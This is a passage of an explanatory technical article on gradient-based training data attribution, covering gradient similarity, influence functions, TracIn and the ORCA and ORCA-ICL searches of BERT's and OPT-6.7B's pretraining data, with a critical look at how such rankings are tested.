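# Gradient-based search for influential pretraining data, and how it is tested

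## What it means for a training document to influence a model

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. For a language model, the examples can be billions of documents, such as web pages, books and code files. Researchers want these estimates partly for practical purposes, such as cleaning up a dataset or choosing a better one, and partly to understand the model. For example, a model may solve a maths problem by stitching together memorised passages or by using something more general, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the answer alone. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) give this uncertainty as a main reason for tracing outputs back to documents in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

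One family of methods uses gradients to search for influential documents. A researcher picks a behaviour, called the query, works out the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make it more likely, and then searches the training data for documents that move them in the same direction. The query may be a single question with its answer or a set of worked examples from a task. The top-ranked documents did not necessarily cause the behaviour, and some researchers have tested this much more thoroughly than others.

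### Pretraining, loss and gradients

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model runs through a huge general corpus, and its parameters are adjusted step by step to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter stage that continues this process on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose.

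The loss on a document measures how badly the model predicts it. Each token contributes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it as the next token. A token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

The gradient of that loss is a list of numbers, one per parameter, and each number says how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. If the entry for some parameter is 3, then raising the parameter by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. The gradient therefore points uphill, and training goes the other way. A gradient-descent step on document d is

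θ′ = θ − η g(d)

where θ stands for all the parameters, g(d) is the gradient of the loss on d, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the length of the step. In practice each step averages the gradients of a whole batch of documents. Pretraining consists of a very long run of such steps.

### Removing, reweighting and training again

"This document influenced the model" can mean at least three different things, and it is easy to measure one of them and report another.

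In the most literal sense, a document influences a model if removing it from the training corpus changes the model's behavior on a query. The document's leave-one-out effect is the difference on that query between the original model and a new one trained from scratch on everything else. Measuring it requires a separate training run for each document, so nobody does this document by document for a large language model.

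Instead of removing the document, we can keep it and slightly raise or lower the weight of its loss in training. We then want the rate at which the query loss changes with that weight. Under conditions discussed below, this rate can be calculated using calculus, without retraining. In a corpus of n documents, each has weight 1/n in the average loss, so removing one is the same as lowering its weight by 1/n. When n is large, that change seems small enough for the rate to predict its effect.

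Another approach is to train the finished model on the document once more and measure how the query loss changes. This needs only the final parameters, which are often all that outsiders have. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that retraining measures a document's contribution to the model during training, while further training measures sensitivity, meaning how much the finished model would respond to the document now. To measure sensitivity, they continue training the final model on the whole training set, repeat this with one example left out, and take the difference, averaged over random orderings of the data. Taking the difference removes the changes that the extra training would have caused without that example.

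These quantities can differ greatly. Suppose a corpus holds fifty copies of one page, and the model learned a date from that page. Removing one copy changes almost nothing, because forty-nine remain. Garima, Liu and colleagues raise this objection to leave-one-out effects in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020). Training the finished model on the page again may also change little, even though the model learned the date from it, because the model already predicts the page well and its gradient is small. Conversely, training the finished model on a page that was never in the corpus can push it strongly towards the query. Garima and colleagues accept such cases as a legitimate use of their score, but note that the page had no part in producing the model.

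### Gradient similarity

The simplest score comes straight out of the gradient-descent step. Write L(q; θ) for the loss on the query. If the parameters move only a little, the query loss changes by roughly its slope times the movement, added up over all the parameters:

L(q; θ′) − L(q; θ) ≈ g(q) · (θ′ − θ)

The dot here is the dot product: multiply matching entries of the two lists and add the results. A step on document d moves the parameters by −η g(d), so

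L(q; θ′) − L(q; θ) ≈ −η g(q) · g(d)

A gradient step on a training document d changes the query loss by about minus the learning rate times the dot product of the loss gradients for d and the query. The document is called a proponent if the dot product is positive, since training on it then improves the model on the query, and an opponent if the dot product is negative.

The approximation drops terms of order η², which is safe when steps are short. Garima and colleagues tested it on a small classifier of handwritten digits and found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step, for 100 test images. There is less reason to trust the approximation over longer stretches of training. Wei and colleagues found, on tabular, image and text data, that scores of this kind sometimes track further training closely at first but lose accuracy as it continues. The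 derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Language models normally train with Adam or a related optimiser, which rescales the step for each parameter separately, and Garima and colleagues say that the formula should change to match.

Garbled or very surprising text gives a high loss and a very long gradient, which can have a large dot product with the gradient of almost any query. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that such outliers lead to overestimates of influence. Garima and colleagues had to filter misclassified examples out of their lists because these appeared as strong proponents or opponents for many different test examples. The common remedy is to divide the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients, which gives a cosine, a number between −1 and 1 that depends only on direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026),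 in *Under the Influence*, scale their scores to unit length for this reason. But under plain gradient descent a longer gradient does move the parameters further, so the cosine estimates the change in query loss from a step of fixed length rather than from an ordinary step.

### The influence function

Gradient similarity treats the document in isolation. In real training, every other document also affects the same parameters, and a change that lowers the loss on one document may raise it a lot on the rest. The influence function accounts for this. Koh and Liang (2017) derive it in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* as follows.

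Let R(θ) be the average loss over all n training documents, and suppose that training has reached the parameters where R is lowest. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the gradients of all the documents cancel out. Now give document d a little extra weight ε. The new minimum sits where the gradient of R plus ε g(d) equals zero. To find it, one needs to know how the gradient of R changes as the parameters move away from the old minimum, and that is what the Hessian H describes. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, or its curvature. After a small movement Δ the gradient of R is about HΔ. Setting HΔ + ε g(d) to zero and solving gives

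Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g(d)

and the query loss changes by the query's slope times this movement:

change in query loss ≈ −ε g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

The quantity g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d) is a dot product of g(q) and g(d), with H⁻¹ correcting for curvature. When it is positive, extra weight on d lowers the query loss. Removing d means setting ε = −1/n, so the estimated leave-one-out effect is a rise in query loss of g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d) / n.

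Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. Where the training loss curves steeply, even a small change to the parameters makes the rest of the corpus harder to predict, so one document's gradient moves them little. A gradient of the same size moves the parameters much further where the loss is nearly flat. Gradient similarity is the special case in which H is the identity matrix and resistance is equal in every direction.

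Correcting for the Hessian can change the sign of a score as well as its size. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored the training images for one test image of a 7. Without the Hessian, every training 7 came out as helpful, because pixel values are never negative and so two images of the same class cannot have a negative product. When they included the Hessian, many of the 7s came out as harmful.

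All of this assumes that the parameters are at a minimum of the training loss, because otherwise the gradients do not cancel. It also assumes that the curvature is positive in every direction, because otherwise H may have no inverse, or the point the formula leads to may not be a minimum.

### A ranking worked by hand

Suppose a model has two parameters and the query gradient is (3, 1). Three documents from a larger corpus have gradients A = (1, 0), B = (0, 2) and C = (6, −12). The curvature is diag(10, 0.5), meaning 10 along the first parameter, 0.5 along the second, and no interaction between them.

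| Document | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine | Curvature-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.32 | 4 |
| C | (6, −12) | 6 | 0.14 | −22.2 |

The dot product ranks the documents C, A, B. Document C ranks first only because its gradient is so long, about 13.4 compared with 1 for A and 2 for B. Its agreement with the query on the first parameter (3 × 6 = 18) outweighs its disagreement on the second (1 × −12 = −12).

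The cosine ranks them A, B, C. It ignores the length of the gradients and compares only their directions. A's gradient is within 19 degrees of the query's, while C's is about 82 degrees away, almost a right angle. The cosine favours documents whose gradient points in nearly the same direction as the query's, no matter how small the gradient is.

With the curvature correction, the order is B, A, C, and C's score is now strongly negative. Inverting H turns the curvatures 10 and 0.5 into multipliers of 0.1 and 2, so the query gradient (3, 1) becomes (0.3, 2). The second parameter, which mattered little before, now dominates. B moves it in the direction that helps the query and scores 4. C moves it much further in the opposite direction and scores 1.8 − 24 = −22.2. Documents score high when they move the model in directions that help the query and that the rest of the corpus constrains only weakly.

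Document C is the most helpful of the three after a single training step, which lowers the query loss by about 0.006 at a learning rate of 0.001. It is the most harmful when it gets more weight throughout training and the model settles again, which raises the query loss. Both results are correct, because the rest of the corpus quickly undoes C's helpful change to the first parameter, where the loss is steep, but not its harmful change to the second, where the loss is flat.

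Koh and Liang first correct the query gradient, which gives (0.3, 2) in this example, and then take the dot product of the corrected gradient with each document's gradient. This order requires the computationally heavy inverse step only once per query, instead of once per document.

This correction can be fragile. In the same example, if the curvature along the second parameter were −0.5 instead of 0.5, the formula would still produce numbers, but B would score −4 and C would score 25.8. If it were zero, the formula would be undefined. Neural networks routinely have flat and negatively curved directions, and their developers usually stop training before any minimum. The standard fix is damping, which adds a constant λ to every curvature. With λ = 1, the example keeps its order of B, A, C. With λ = 100, the constant outweighs the real curvature, and the order returns to C, A, B, as with the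 plain dot product. A damped influence function therefore falls between the undamped formula and the dot product, and the researcher's choice of λ determines how close it is to each.

Koh and Liang tested how well such scores predict the effect of removing examples from a real network. On a small image network that had not finished converging, estimates for the 100 most influential examples correlated at 0.86 with the measured effect of removing them. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and each retraining run started from the already trained parameters instead of from scratch, which makes the comparison considerably easier. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that influence estimates agreed well with leave-one-out retraining for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, but poorly for neural networks. They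 attribute most of the mismatch to the two methods measuring different things. Real retraining starts from random parameters, has no damping to hold it near the old solution, and often trains an unfinished model for longer. They conclude that the influence function in a neural network estimates a more local effect, which is what changes if a document's weight shifts while the parameters and predictions stay close to those of the trained model.

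That quantity is defensible, but it is closer to the effect of further training than to the effect of removal. Wei and colleagues derive both rules as approximations to further training. Keeping only the slope of the loss gives the dot product, and keeping the curvature as well gives the influence function. In their experiments, influence functions stayed more stable as further training went on but never matched the peak accuracy of the simpler scores. Justifying the curvature correction in large models therefore requires experiments on those models.

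### From robust statistics to TracIn

The influence function is much older than deep learning. Statisticians in the 1970s wanted to know how much a single odd observation could distort a fitted model. Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife dates from 1972, Hampel's influence function from 1974, and Cook's work on influential observations in regression from 1977. The datasets were tiny. Koh and Liang mention a 1980 study with 24 data points and 10 parameters, which was small enough to solve exactly.

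In 2017, Koh and Liang added a way to compute the correction for models with many parameters without writing out the Hessian, and they showed why it was useful. In one demonstration, they took hospital records of about 20,000 diabetic patients and removed all but four of the children. Three of those four had returned to hospital soon after discharge. A classifier trained on these records misclassified many children in the test set. It was hard to see why from the model's coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. But when they computed influence scores for a misclassified child, each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

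TracIn, introduced by Garima and colleagues (later papers often cite it under the surname Pruthi), measures influence over the course of training and does not use the Hessian. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) contrasts it with earlier methods, which define influence through changes to the training set, whereas TracIn keeps the set fixed and tracks how the parameters change over time. In its ideal form, a document's influence is the total drop in query loss over the steps that used that document. The influences of all documents sum to exactly the fall in query loss from the start of training to the end, a property that influence functions lack.

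The ideal form needs training on one example at a time, which is far too slow in practice, and a record of every step. The practical version uses checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved at intervals, and sums the gradient products over them:

TracIn(d, q) = Σ ηᵢ gᵢ(d) · gᵢ(q)

Here i runs over the checkpoints, and gᵢ and ηᵢ are the gradients and the learning rate at checkpoint i. Using only some checkpoints makes the scores somewhat less accurate, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, and the choice of checkpoints matters. In the digit experiment, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full step-by-step calculation better than the last checkpoint did, because gradients are small by the end of training. Garima and colleagues warn that scores from the final model alone could be noisy. However, researchers often have only the final model, and TracIn with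 a single final checkpoint is just gradient similarity.

TracIn's developers tested it by giving wrong labels to 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and ranking every image by its influence on its own loss. TracIn placed more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the first fifth of the ranking, while influence functions and a third method each placed less than 50% there. This is good evidence that the score finds outliers, but much weaker evidence that it finds the documents behind a particular ability.

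### Why a pretraining corpus is harder than a fine-tuning set

A document's gradient has one number for each of the model's parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Storing the gradients for a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples would take 140 terabytes, which is awkward but possible. Storing them for a pretraining corpus of a billion documents would take 14 million terabytes.

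Recomputing the gradients avoids the need to store them. But Grosse and colleagues point out that searching an entire pretraining corpus would be as expensive as pretraining, which cost millions of dollars for models of that time, and that a naive search would repeat this expense for every query. Researchers therefore compress the gradients, share one pass over the corpus among many queries, or search only part of it. The Hessian is even harder to compute and store because its number of entries is the square of the number of parameters. Influence functions at this scale therefore depend on approximations such as EK-FAC, which treats the network layer by layer.

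Cost is not the only obstacle to measuring influence in pretraining. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's parameters only a little, so gradients taken at its start or end can plausibly describe the whole process. Pretraining starts from random parameters and changes them far more, so a gradient at the final checkpoint describes only the end of training. The true effect of one document in a billion is also tiny. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Data Attribution* that models trained with and without a single example are often indistinguishable, even after averaging over several training runs with different random starts. The effect of a single pretraining document may therefore be too small to measure, let alone estimate.

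### Ways to test a ranking

Because single effects are so faint, most tests at this scale work with groups of documents. This brings in an assumption of its own, that the influence of a group is the sum of the influences of its members, and Deng and colleagues warn that it can fail. The main tests are these:

- Leave-one-out retraining: drop one document, train again, and compare the change in query loss with the estimate.
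- Random-subset retraining: train many models on random parts of the data and see whether summed scores predict their results on the query.
- Retraining test: train again with the top-ranked documents removed, repeated or replaced, alongside a control that uses random documents.
- Continued pretraining test: train the finished model briefly on the top-ranked documents and measure the behaviour again.
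- Tail-patch: do the same with one document and a single training step.
- Data selection: train on the highest-scoring documents and compare the model with one trained on a random selection.
- Mislabelled examples: corrupt some labels on purpose and count how many of those examples the ranking brings to the top.
- Fact tracing: check whether the top documents state the fact in the query, with BM25, a keyword search that ignores the model, as the baseline.

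## ORCA: searching BERT's pretraining data with task gradients

In *ORCA*, Han and Tsvetkov (2022) were the first to search a pretraining corpus with the gradient of a whole task. They studied BERT-large, a Google language model that learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. BERT can sort film reviews into positive and negative with no training on that task, and they wanted to know which pretraining data made this possible. They supposed that a very small part of the data supports the task much more than the rest does, and that people could learn something about the model by reading that part.

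### Turning a task into a gradient

To make BERT classify reviews from IMDB, a standard dataset, Han and Tsvetkov put the words "It was" and a blank in front of each review, then compared the probabilities of "good" and "bad" in the blank. Words that stand for the possible answers in this way are called label words. The other task was MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For MNLI, the blank goes between the two sentences, and the label words are "yes", "no" and "maybe".

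The loss on a task example is the usual loss, computed only for the correct label word. A small step against the gradient of the average loss over the whole task dataset should make BERT better at the task as a whole.

Han and Tsvetkov then needed a measure of how well a set S of pretraining examples supports the task. Leaving S out and pretraining BERT again would have cost far too much, so they went the other way and let the finished model train on S once more:

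Q(S) = accuracy after training on S − accuracy of the original model

This is a continued pretraining test, and in ORCA it also defines the goal of the search. ORCA limits S to at most 2,000 examples, partly so that people can inspect it and partly so that the extra training does not overfit. Trying every set of 2,000 examples from a corpus of millions is infeasible, so ORCA uses gradients to find a good set, which is not guaranteed to be the best.

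### The search, round by round

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Compute the task gradient at the original BERT.
2. Compute the gradient of each pretraining example and its cosine with the task gradient.
3. Keep the 100 examples with the highest cosine.
4. Train the original BERT briefly on everything selected so far.
5. Compute the task gradient again at the updated model, and return to step 2.

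After 20 rounds the set holds 2,000 examples, and Q(S) is the accuracy of the model trained on all of them. Step 4 restarts from the original BERT each round, so the examples form an unordered set.

Han and Tsvetkov select the 2,000 examples over several rounds, rather than all at once, because several kinds of example may help in combination and a single gradient would pick out only one kind. For instance, if the original BERT answers "bad" too rarely, the task gradient selects examples that make "bad" more likely as the first hundred. Training on them reduces that error, so the new task gradient selects a different kind of example. *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data* (Han, Simig and colleagues, 2023), which later adapted the method to in-context learning, adds that iterating reduces noise and may prevent a selection that helps with only one class.

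In step 2, the gradients of the pretraining examples can come from different versions of the model. In the default, "lagged" variant, they always come from the original BERT, while the task gradient comes from the latest model. In the variant without lag, both come from the latest model. Han and Tsvetkov thought the lag might make the method more stable, but the lagged cosine compares gradients at two different points, so it does not exactly estimate the effect of a step from either.

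BERT's pretraining data consist of English Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of novels. Han and Tsvetkov could search only a random 0.5% of it, or 52,640 passages of 512 tokens. BERT's training hides 15% of the tokens in a passage and scores all the guesses together. To see which word mattered, Han and Tsvetkov treated each hidden token as a separate example, which gave 3,924,635 examples, or about 75 per passage. With batches of 16, training on the final set takes at most 125 updates.

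### Accuracy after the extra training

Han and Tsvetkov compared ORCA with 2,000 random examples, a search for embedding neighbours, and a version of ORCA that uses embeddings in place of gradients. An embedding is the list of numbers that BERT computes for a word in its context. The neighbours are pretraining examples whose hidden word has an embedding close to that of the correct label word in a task example. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

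| Extra training data | IMDB | MNLI | IMDB, tuned prompt | MNLI, tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BERT) | 73.50 | 43.70 | 87.83 | 70.19 |
| Random | 71.25 | 42.56 | 86.06 | 69.07 |
| Embedding neighbours | 76.55 | 45.15 | 86.53 | 68.93 |
| ORCA with embeddings | 75.11 | 43.74 | 87.80 | 68.45 |
| ORCA, no lag | 84.51 | 45.46 | 87.65 | 68.79 |
| ORCA | 84.33 | 46.06 | 88.10 | 68.61 |

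On IMDB, ORCA gains 10.8 points over the original model and 13.1 over training on random data. The second comparison is fairer because extra training on random data slightly harms BERT. In one run, accuracy had already reached 81.60 within the first 500 selected examples, or about 32 updates. On MNLI, where guessing would score about 33, ORCA gains 2.4 points over the original model and less than one point over the embedding neighbours.

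The last two columns give results for models that had already been prompt-tuned. Prompt tuning puts a sequence of adjustable vectors in front of the prompt and trains them on labelled task examples, leaving the rest of the model almost untouched. Han and Tsvetkov used 100 labelled examples per class for IMDB and 10,000 per class for MNLI. ORCA's data then raised accuracy on IMDB by only 0.27 points. On MNLI, the data lowered accuracy by 1.58 points, slightly more than random data did. Han and Tsvetkov suggest that a tuned prompt is already so specialised that the pretraining data have little to add.

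### Novels and label words

BookCorpus supplied 23.5% of the examples that ORCA searched, but 64.1% of those it selected for IMDB and 99.0% of those it selected for MNLI. Han and Tsvetkov find this reasonable for sentiment, since Wikipedia, unlike novels, aims for neutrality. They are less comfortable with the MNLI result, since one might prefer a model to draw on factual text for that task. They suspect that the label words explain it, because "yes" and "maybe" are common in dialogue but rare in an encyclopedia.

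The hidden words support that suspicion. In ORCA's selection for IMDB, 55.9% of them were exactly "good" or "bad", and many others were near-synonyms such as "horrible" and "terrible". For MNLI, 59.4% were exactly "yes", "no" or "maybe". The passages around them had little to do with the tasks. One IMDB selection is a remark that a sloppy system is probably good enough for bacteria, and one for MNLI comes from a scene in which a man asks a woman whether she can walk and hopes the answer is yes. Han and Tsvetkov also measured the statistical similarity between the selected passages and the task texts. The scores were between 0.512 and 0.577, mostly no higher than for random passages, whereas the training and test portions of each task scored above 0.99 against each other.

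Han and Tsvetkov conclude that BERT relies heavily on BookCorpus for these tasks. But the variant without lag reached almost the same IMDB accuracy with a very different set, in which 92.6% of the examples came from BookCorpus and 90.0% of the hidden words were label words. If such different sets work about equally well, neither set's composition is strong evidence of which data BERT originally depended on.

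### Learning the task or rebalancing two words

Two weaknesses in the design make the accuracy figures harder to interpret. First, ORCA used the 25,000 labelled reviews of the IMDB test set and the 9,815 labelled pairs of an MNLI validation set both to guide the search and to measure its success. BERT never trained on these examples, and 2,000 passages from novels can hardly encode the answers to 25,000 reviews. However, the selected passages can encode the model's overall errors on the test set, such as a preference for one answer. The embedding neighbours also used the correct labels, but the random baseline did not. In later work, Han and colleagues partly separated the two uses by guiding the search with 500 examples per task and evaluating on the full dataset and on other tasks.

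The search could also select the same example in every round, up to 20 times. Han and Tsvetkov allowed this because they were searching so little of the corpus. The 2,000 selections may therefore contain far fewer distinct examples, and "training on S once more" can mean training on one sentence 20 times.

A more basic problem is that BERT may have become more accurate without getting better at telling good reviews from bad ones. A model can rank reviews well and still score poorly because it is biased towards one of the label words in every context. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2023), in *Unleashing the Multilingual Encoder Potential*, give an example with BERT-base, the smaller version of the model. Given only a blank, it splits the probability between "good" and "bad" 0.92 to 0.08. On a balanced set of Amazon reviews, they improved its performance by more than 25% just by raising the probability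 of "good" required to call a review positive from 0.5 to about 0.95.

This kind of bias directly affects task gradients. BERT's output layer has an offset for every word in its vocabulary, and raising the offset makes the word more likely in every context. The slope of the task loss along a label word's offset equals the average probability that BERT gives the word minus the share of examples for which it is correct. If half the reviews are positive and BERT gives "good" an average probability of 0.3 and "bad" 0.1, the slopes are −0.2 and −0.4, so a gradient step raises both offsets but raises the one for "bad" twice as much. Training on any pretraining example whose hidden word is "bad" also raises that offset, whatever the passage is about. Offsets are a tiny fraction of the parameters, but the output layer's weights for each word can produce a similar effect. This would explain why ORCA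 picks so many label words in irrelevant passages.

Such a correction can recover a lot of accuracy. In *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) rescaled the probabilities of the label words so that each class came up equally often on average, without any training or labelled data. Averaged over many prompts and choices of label words, this raised the accuracy of FLAN-T5 large from 85.4% to 93.1% on IMDB and from 43.5% to 69.8% on MNLI. Google had already trained that model to follow instructions on similar tasks, so it probably had more ability for the correction to uncover than BERT did.

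The closest parallel to ORCA's brief update is an experiment on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (He, Long and Roy, 2024) trained RoBERTa on a single batch of 32 meaningless inputs, such as "Words without message", to give every label word the same probability. The training changed only about 0.1% of the parameters, all of them bias terms. Zero-shot accuracy rose on all eight classification datasets, for example from 47.0% to 54.5% on a news-topic task and from 31.5% to 37.5% on a five-way sentiment task. The model cannot have learned these tasks from the inputs, which contained no information about them.

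Some of ORCA's results fit the same explanation. Most of the gain on IMDB came within a few dozen updates, and it almost vanished after prompt tuning, which can itself correct a bias between label words. One result seems to conflict with this explanation, because 94.8% of the hidden words among the embedding neighbours for IMDB were label words, yet these examples added only about three points. Training often on "good" and "bad" is therefore not enough. But the embedding search ignores the model's current errors, which ORCA recomputes in every round, so the search could not look for the mixture of the two words that would correct them.

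This does not prove that ORCA only rebalanced the label words. Adjusting the original BERT's decision threshold and measuring how much of the 10.8-point gain remains would help to settle the question, but Han and Tsvetkov's baselines do not include this control. Until someone runs it, the IMDB result is good evidence that gradients can find data that improve a model's score, but weak evidence that the model learned about sentiment from those data.

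### What a continued pretraining test can show

Even if the control favoured ORCA and the selected examples did improve BERT's classification of reviews, that would not show that BERT had learned to classify reviews from them during its original pretraining. The cosine uses gradients at or very near the finished model, so it predicts the effect of one more training step from there. Continued pretraining tests that prediction by taking further steps, so it too measures only how the examples affect an already trained model.

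The labelled IMDB reviews would probably pass the same test easily, although BERT was not pretrained on them. ORCA avoids crediting such text by searching only BERT's pretraining data. However, a passage's presence in that data does not show that it had the same effect during the original pretraining.

The mathematics shows what is missing. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, consider a document d that the model trained on at step s and estimate what would have happened if that step had left it out. Under plain gradient descent, the loss on a query q at the final step T would be higher by about

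η g_T(q) · M g_s(d)

Here η is the learning rate at step s, g_s(d) is the document's gradient at that step, and g_T(q) is the query's gradient at the end of training. The matrix M accounts for the training steps after s. It is the product of the factors I − η_k H_k for each later step k, where I is the identity matrix, η_k is the learning rate at step k, and H_k is the curvature of the loss on that step's batch.

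Gradient similarity at the final model replaces g_s(d) with g_T(d) and leaves M out. This is accurate for a document seen at the very end of training, because no later steps follow and the two gradients are almost the same. For earlier documents it can be badly wrong. In a direction where the learning rate times the curvature is 0.1, each later step keeps 90% of the document's effect, so only 0.5% is left after 50 steps. Where the product is 0.001, 95% is left after 50 steps. A continued pretraining test amounts to moving every document to the end of training, where no later steps reduce its effect.

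A text's influence fades fastest when later documents cover the same subject. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an early text on quantum computing loses influence if many similar texts follow, and keeps it if few do. A score that depends only on the final model gives two copies of a text the same value, even if one appeared at the start of training and the other near the end. When Wang and colleagues applied their estimate to Pythia-410M, a small open language model, they found that average influence was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end.

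A document's effect can even reverse during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to list the features of animals and plants. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, "dog" helped it with "sparrow". Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, "dog" made it worse at "sparrow". Retraining without "dog" showed the same pattern. They also removed examples for short periods, which did the most damage when the examples' estimated influence was at its peak. In language models they observed similar sudden changes in influence scores. A score from the end of training could therefore mark an example as harmful even though it had taught the model something essential.

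The opposite error occurs when the model already predicts an example so well that the example's gradient is close to zero. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues call this saturation in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022). Taking the cosine does not fix it, because rescaling the gradient does not recover the lost information about how the model learned the example.

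Han and Tsvetkov acknowledge this problem. BERT might have overfitted to a relevant example early on, so that further training on it would change nothing. They consider the risk limited because the model is unlikely to have overfitted to every example related to a given task in such a large corpus. This is a fair answer to the concern that the search finds nothing relevant, but it doesn't address the concern that the search finds examples that help the trained model now but did little during pretraining. They also say that data outside S may well have contributed, for example by teaching BERT grammar, and that they are looking only for direct support. However, the test cannot separate direct from indirect support in the original training, because it never revisits that training.

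Even the prediction about further training is uncertain for single examples. Wei and colleagues compared gradient scores with the results of further training for a BERT model fine-tuned to classify sentiment. The agreement was much lower than on their tabular datasets, and they concede that one might see no real similarity. The plain dot product generally did better than the cosine, which their theory does not support. ORCA's test is easier to pass, since a group of 2,000 examples only has to help on the whole. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) later compared ORCA's scoring rule with several others, and also had to use further training because retraining at that scale was infeasible.

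As a remedy, Han and Tsvetkov propose repeating the extra training at checkpoints throughout pretraining, which they lacked the resources to do. This would at least catch examples that matter only early on. Garima and colleagues found that different checkpoints of an image classifier ranked different mislabelled pictures highest, mostly deer and frogs at one stage and trucks at another, probably because the model learned these classes at different times. But they also point out that a checkpoint score can be read as the effect an example would have had if the model had trained on it at each of those checkpoints. BERT may have trained on the passage at some other point, and only retraining without the passage would show what the model would have been like without it.

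## The pretraining data behind in-context learning in OPT-6.7B

In-context learning is a model's ability to perform a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. A user might show a model eight text messages, each marked as spam or not, followed by a ninth for the model to classify. Ordinary documents rarely look like this, so it is unclear what in the pretraining data produces this ability. Han and colleagues adapted ORCA to search for that data in OPT-6.7B, an openly released Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as BERT-large.

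### Putting demonstrations into the guiding loss

The adapted method, ORCA-ICL, keeps ORCA's loop of scoring, selecting and briefly training, but computes the task gradient from a different loss. For an input x with correct answer y, the loss is

−log p(y | demonstrations, x)

The demonstrations are labelled examples from the same task. Han and colleagues used 500 inputs per task, balanced across the possible answers. They put four randomly chosen demonstrations of each answer, in shuffled order, before every input.

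The search covered 2.5 million sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 3% of OPT's pretraining data. It selected 400 sequences per round for at most five rounds, so the final training took no more than 125 updates. Even so, the search took about a week on 32 GPUs for each task. To save computation, it processed sequences in groups of four and gave all four the same score. Each score therefore covered 8,192 tokens, whereas ORCA had scored one hidden word at a time. Some sequences were probably selected only because of the others in their group, which makes any later analysis of what the selected data have in common less precise.

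To choose the tasks, Han and colleagues started with 48 classification tasks from a public collection and kept those on which demonstrations improved OPT's performance by at least 10%. Of the 17 that remained, they picked six they considered typical:

- SST-2: is a film review positive or negative?
- AG News: what is a news item about?
- Story Cloze: is a story coherent?
- SMS Spam: is a text message spam?
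- Sentiment 140: is a tweet positive or negative?
- TweetQA: is an answer to a question about a tweet correct?

### Accuracy after training on the selected data

The main result comes from a continued pretraining test, which has the same general limits as ORCA's. Han and colleagues trained the original OPT for one pass over the selected sequences and compared it with five models trained on random selections of equal size. The table shows percent accuracy on the same task that guided the search. The random column gives the mean and standard deviation of the five runs, and the last two columns come from a control discussed below.

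| Task | Original | Random data | Selected data | Original, no demonstrations | Selected data, no demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 75.47 | 75.87 ± 1.64 | 83.15 | 46.82 | 46.83 |
| AG News | 74.12 | 73.77 ± 0.41 | 75.40 | 46.14 | 44.05 |
| Story Cloze | 66.09 | 65.25 ± 1.52 | 67.47 | 50.43 | 51.39 |
| SMS Spam | 45.07 | 46.55 ± 4.24 | 64.69 | 44.41 | 43.84 |
| Sentiment 140 | 67.23 | 66.00 ± 1.41 | 66.66 | 55.84 | 54.90 |
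| TweetQA | 62.36 | 61.33 ± 0.80 | 61.31 | 50.44 | 50.32 |

Han and colleagues count a selection as effective if it beats random data by more than one standard deviation. The selected data met this standard on the first four tasks. On Sentiment 140, the selected data did slightly better than random data but left the model slightly worse than before. On TweetQA, the selected data did no better than random data. Han and colleagues suggest that patterns in TweetQA's demonstrations are harder to carry over to a new input because the task depends on facts rather than cues such as emotional words.

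The paper's abstract reports an improvement of "up to 18%". This is the percentage-point gap on SMS Spam between the selected and the random data (64.69 − 46.55 = 18.14). The gain over the original model on that task is 19.6 points. The average gain over random data is 5.0 points across the six tasks, and 2.4 points without SMS Spam.

SMS Spam is also an odd choice for the headline result. According to the published figures, demonstrations raised the original model's accuracy on it only from 44.41% to 45.07%, although a 10% improvement was supposed to be a condition for including a task. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. With two possible answers, 45% accuracy is also worse than chance, so the model may have been giving one answer far too often. Training that only corrected this bias could raise accuracy a lot, as it may have done for BERT on film reviews.

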